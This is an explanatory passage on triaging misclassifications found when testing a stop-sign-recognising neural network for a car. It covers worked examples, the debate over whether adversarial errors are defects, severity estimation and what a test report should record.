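Suppose a car brakes when its network recognises a stop sign, and a search has found three true misclassifications, in all of which the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

| | Dusk | Seven steps | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes needed | Darkening by 0.12 | Seven, in one exact order | A band of glare and some motion blur |
| Failures on 100 other seeds | 62 | 1 | 18 |
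| Natural photographs misread | 31 of 100 at dusk, 2 of 100 in daylight | No such photographs found | 2 of 9 |
| Failures of two other networks on those seeds | 4 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 15 and 20 |
| Failures on 100 new seeds after retraining with more such pictures | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| The same, retrained without them | 60 | 1 | 17 |

The dusk failure points to a serious fault. It recurs on most seeds, needs only one mild change to the image and shows up in real photographs. Other networks don't have this problem, and training on extra dusk photographs almost removes it, so the original training set probably contained too few of them. Dusk comes every day, and the error could send a car through a junction without stopping. The team should fix this before release.

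The seven-step failure looks tolerable for this use. It rarely recurs, disappears when the steps are reordered, and doesn't resemble anything a camera is known to produce. The team should record it and move on. A security tester would still want to know whether an attacker could make those seven changes to the camera's picture.

It is still unclear whether the low-sun failure is a serious fault. It recurs too often to be a quirk of one photograph, but nine natural photographs are far too few to estimate the error rate well. With two errors in nine, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. The other networks do no better, which could mean that the training data for all three lacks such pictures or that glare hides too much of the sign. After retraining, the network had 11 failures, compared with 17 for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

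Settling the question requires more data than the team has now. They could collect 200 photographs by driving towards the low winter sun for a few weeks, enough to narrow the range considerably. Until then, the report should call the failure undecided, and whoever is responsible for the car has to choose between waiting, limiting when the system may operate, and accepting the risk. Because the failure could cause a collision, it would be wrong to assume it is harmless in the meantime.

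### Is every such error a defect?

Some researchers would call all three failures defects. Aghababaeyan and colleagues state that a misprediction implies a fault in the network. Hu and colleagues hold that a system should see what a person can see, which leads to much the same conclusion for pictures that people read easily. If people can read a picture, it contains the necessary information, so the error was avoidable. On this view, rarity does little to excuse a failure, because nobody knows how often most combinations occur and a large fleet will encounter even rare ones.

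Others reply that only errors that are likely or have serious consequences should count as defects. They argue that a search can find errors in practically any network, so finding one more tells the developer little, and calling every error a defect doesn't help a team decide what to repair. Repairing an error can also reduce accuracy on other inputs. The two papers on locating faults mentioned at the start likewise don't treat every wrong classification as a bug.

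Ilyas and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the errors arise because networks rely on patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the label. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly until a network gave it some other label, such as "cat" for a dog, and stored it under that label. Almost all the labels in the new training set looked wrong to a person. Yet a fresh network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the imperceptible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

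If that is right, the network did what its training rewarded, and at least some of its strange errors aren't malfunctions. Several researchers published replies in the journal *Distill* the same year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered pictures that fooled a network but were useless for training a new one, which suggests that some of these errors are bugs. Gabriel Goh found that part of the original result came from traces of patterns that people also use. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that tiny pixel changes are only one case of a wider problem: networks depend on superficial patterns that ordinary disturbances such as fog can also destroy. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some errors can be bugs while others result from what the training rewarded.

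The experiments used tiny, targeted pixel changes, so they don't show how many failures under rotation or darkening have the same origin. A pattern can also predict the label in a test set without being safe to rely on. Suppose most of the stop sign photos in a training set came from one sharp camera, which gave the signs' edges a distinctive texture. The network learns to rely on that texture, so it fails when a slight blur removes it, even though the octagon and the word are still readable. Training worked as intended, but the choice of data was a fault because the system was meant for every kind of camera.

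Much of the dispute goes away if the report records every true misclassification, as the stricter side wants, and the team decides what to repair first by how likely each failure is and how serious its consequences would be. The two sides still disagree about failures whose likelihood nobody has measured. The stricter view is safer for these when an error could injure someone, because otherwise a team could call its failures "unlikely" just because it hadn't looked for natural examples.

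### Severity depends on the use

The network's scores don't measure how serious an error is. A score of 0.99 for the wrong class means only that it scored far above the other classes. The thresholds in the MetaVLM experiments were likewise based on how far the output moved, regardless of the consequences.

The direction of the error also matters. A car that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit can drive into crossing traffic, and one that makes the opposite mistake can brake for no reason in front of a lorry. Confusing a limit of 50 with one of 60 is usually less dangerous than either. The danger depends on what each error causes in traffic, which a network's class scores don't measure.

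A rough calculation shows which facts are needed. Let $N$ be the number of stop signs that a fleet passes each day, $p$ the share seen under the troublesome condition, $r$ the network's error rate under that condition, and $m$ the share of errors that the rest of the system fails to catch. The expected number of missed stops per day is

$$N \times p \times r \times m$$

Suppose 1,000 cars each pass 50 stop signs a day, one sign in 10,000 appears under the condition, the network misreads half of those, and a stored map catches nine errors in ten. The fleet would then miss an average of $50{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$ stops a day, or one every four days. The tester can measure only the misreading rate, $r$, by testing the network. The other three figures come from people who know the roads, the fleet and the car, and somebody still has to decide whether one missed stop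 every four days is acceptable.

### What a test report must state

Other people can check that decision only if the report contains the facts behind it:

- **The system.** The version of the network, the precision of its weights and the preprocessing code.
- **The seeds.** How many there were, where they came from, and whether the network classified all of them correctly at the start.
- **The changes.** Every transformation with its range, the permitted orders and repeats, and any limit on the total change.
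- **The search.** The algorithm, its objective, the number of network runs, the number of repetitions, and the result of random search with the same budget.
- **The counts.** The number of inputs generated, the number misclassified, and the number of seeds with at least one failure.
- **The validity checks.** Which filters rejected inputs, how many people judged how many inputs, what they were asked, and how many cases they disputed.
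- **The groups.** How the tester grouped the failures, with which settings, and how many failures fitted no group.
- **The triage.** The answer to each of the six questions for each group, including "not tested" and "undecided".
- **The use.** What the system will do with the answer, the assumed frequency of each condition, the cost of an error, and who made these judgements.
- **Examples.** Seeds and changed inputs from each group, drawn at random rather than picked for effect, with the exact sequence so that others can repeat it.

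For the dusk failure, a usable entry might read: "Darkening by 0.12 made the network misread 62 of 100 stop signs. The network also misread 31 of 100 real photographs taken at dusk, compared with 2 of 100 taken in daylight. Retraining with more dusk photographs reduced the failures from darkening from 62 to 5 on new seeds. The vehicle safety lead rated the fault as blocking release because the car has no other way to detect a stop sign on unmapped roads."
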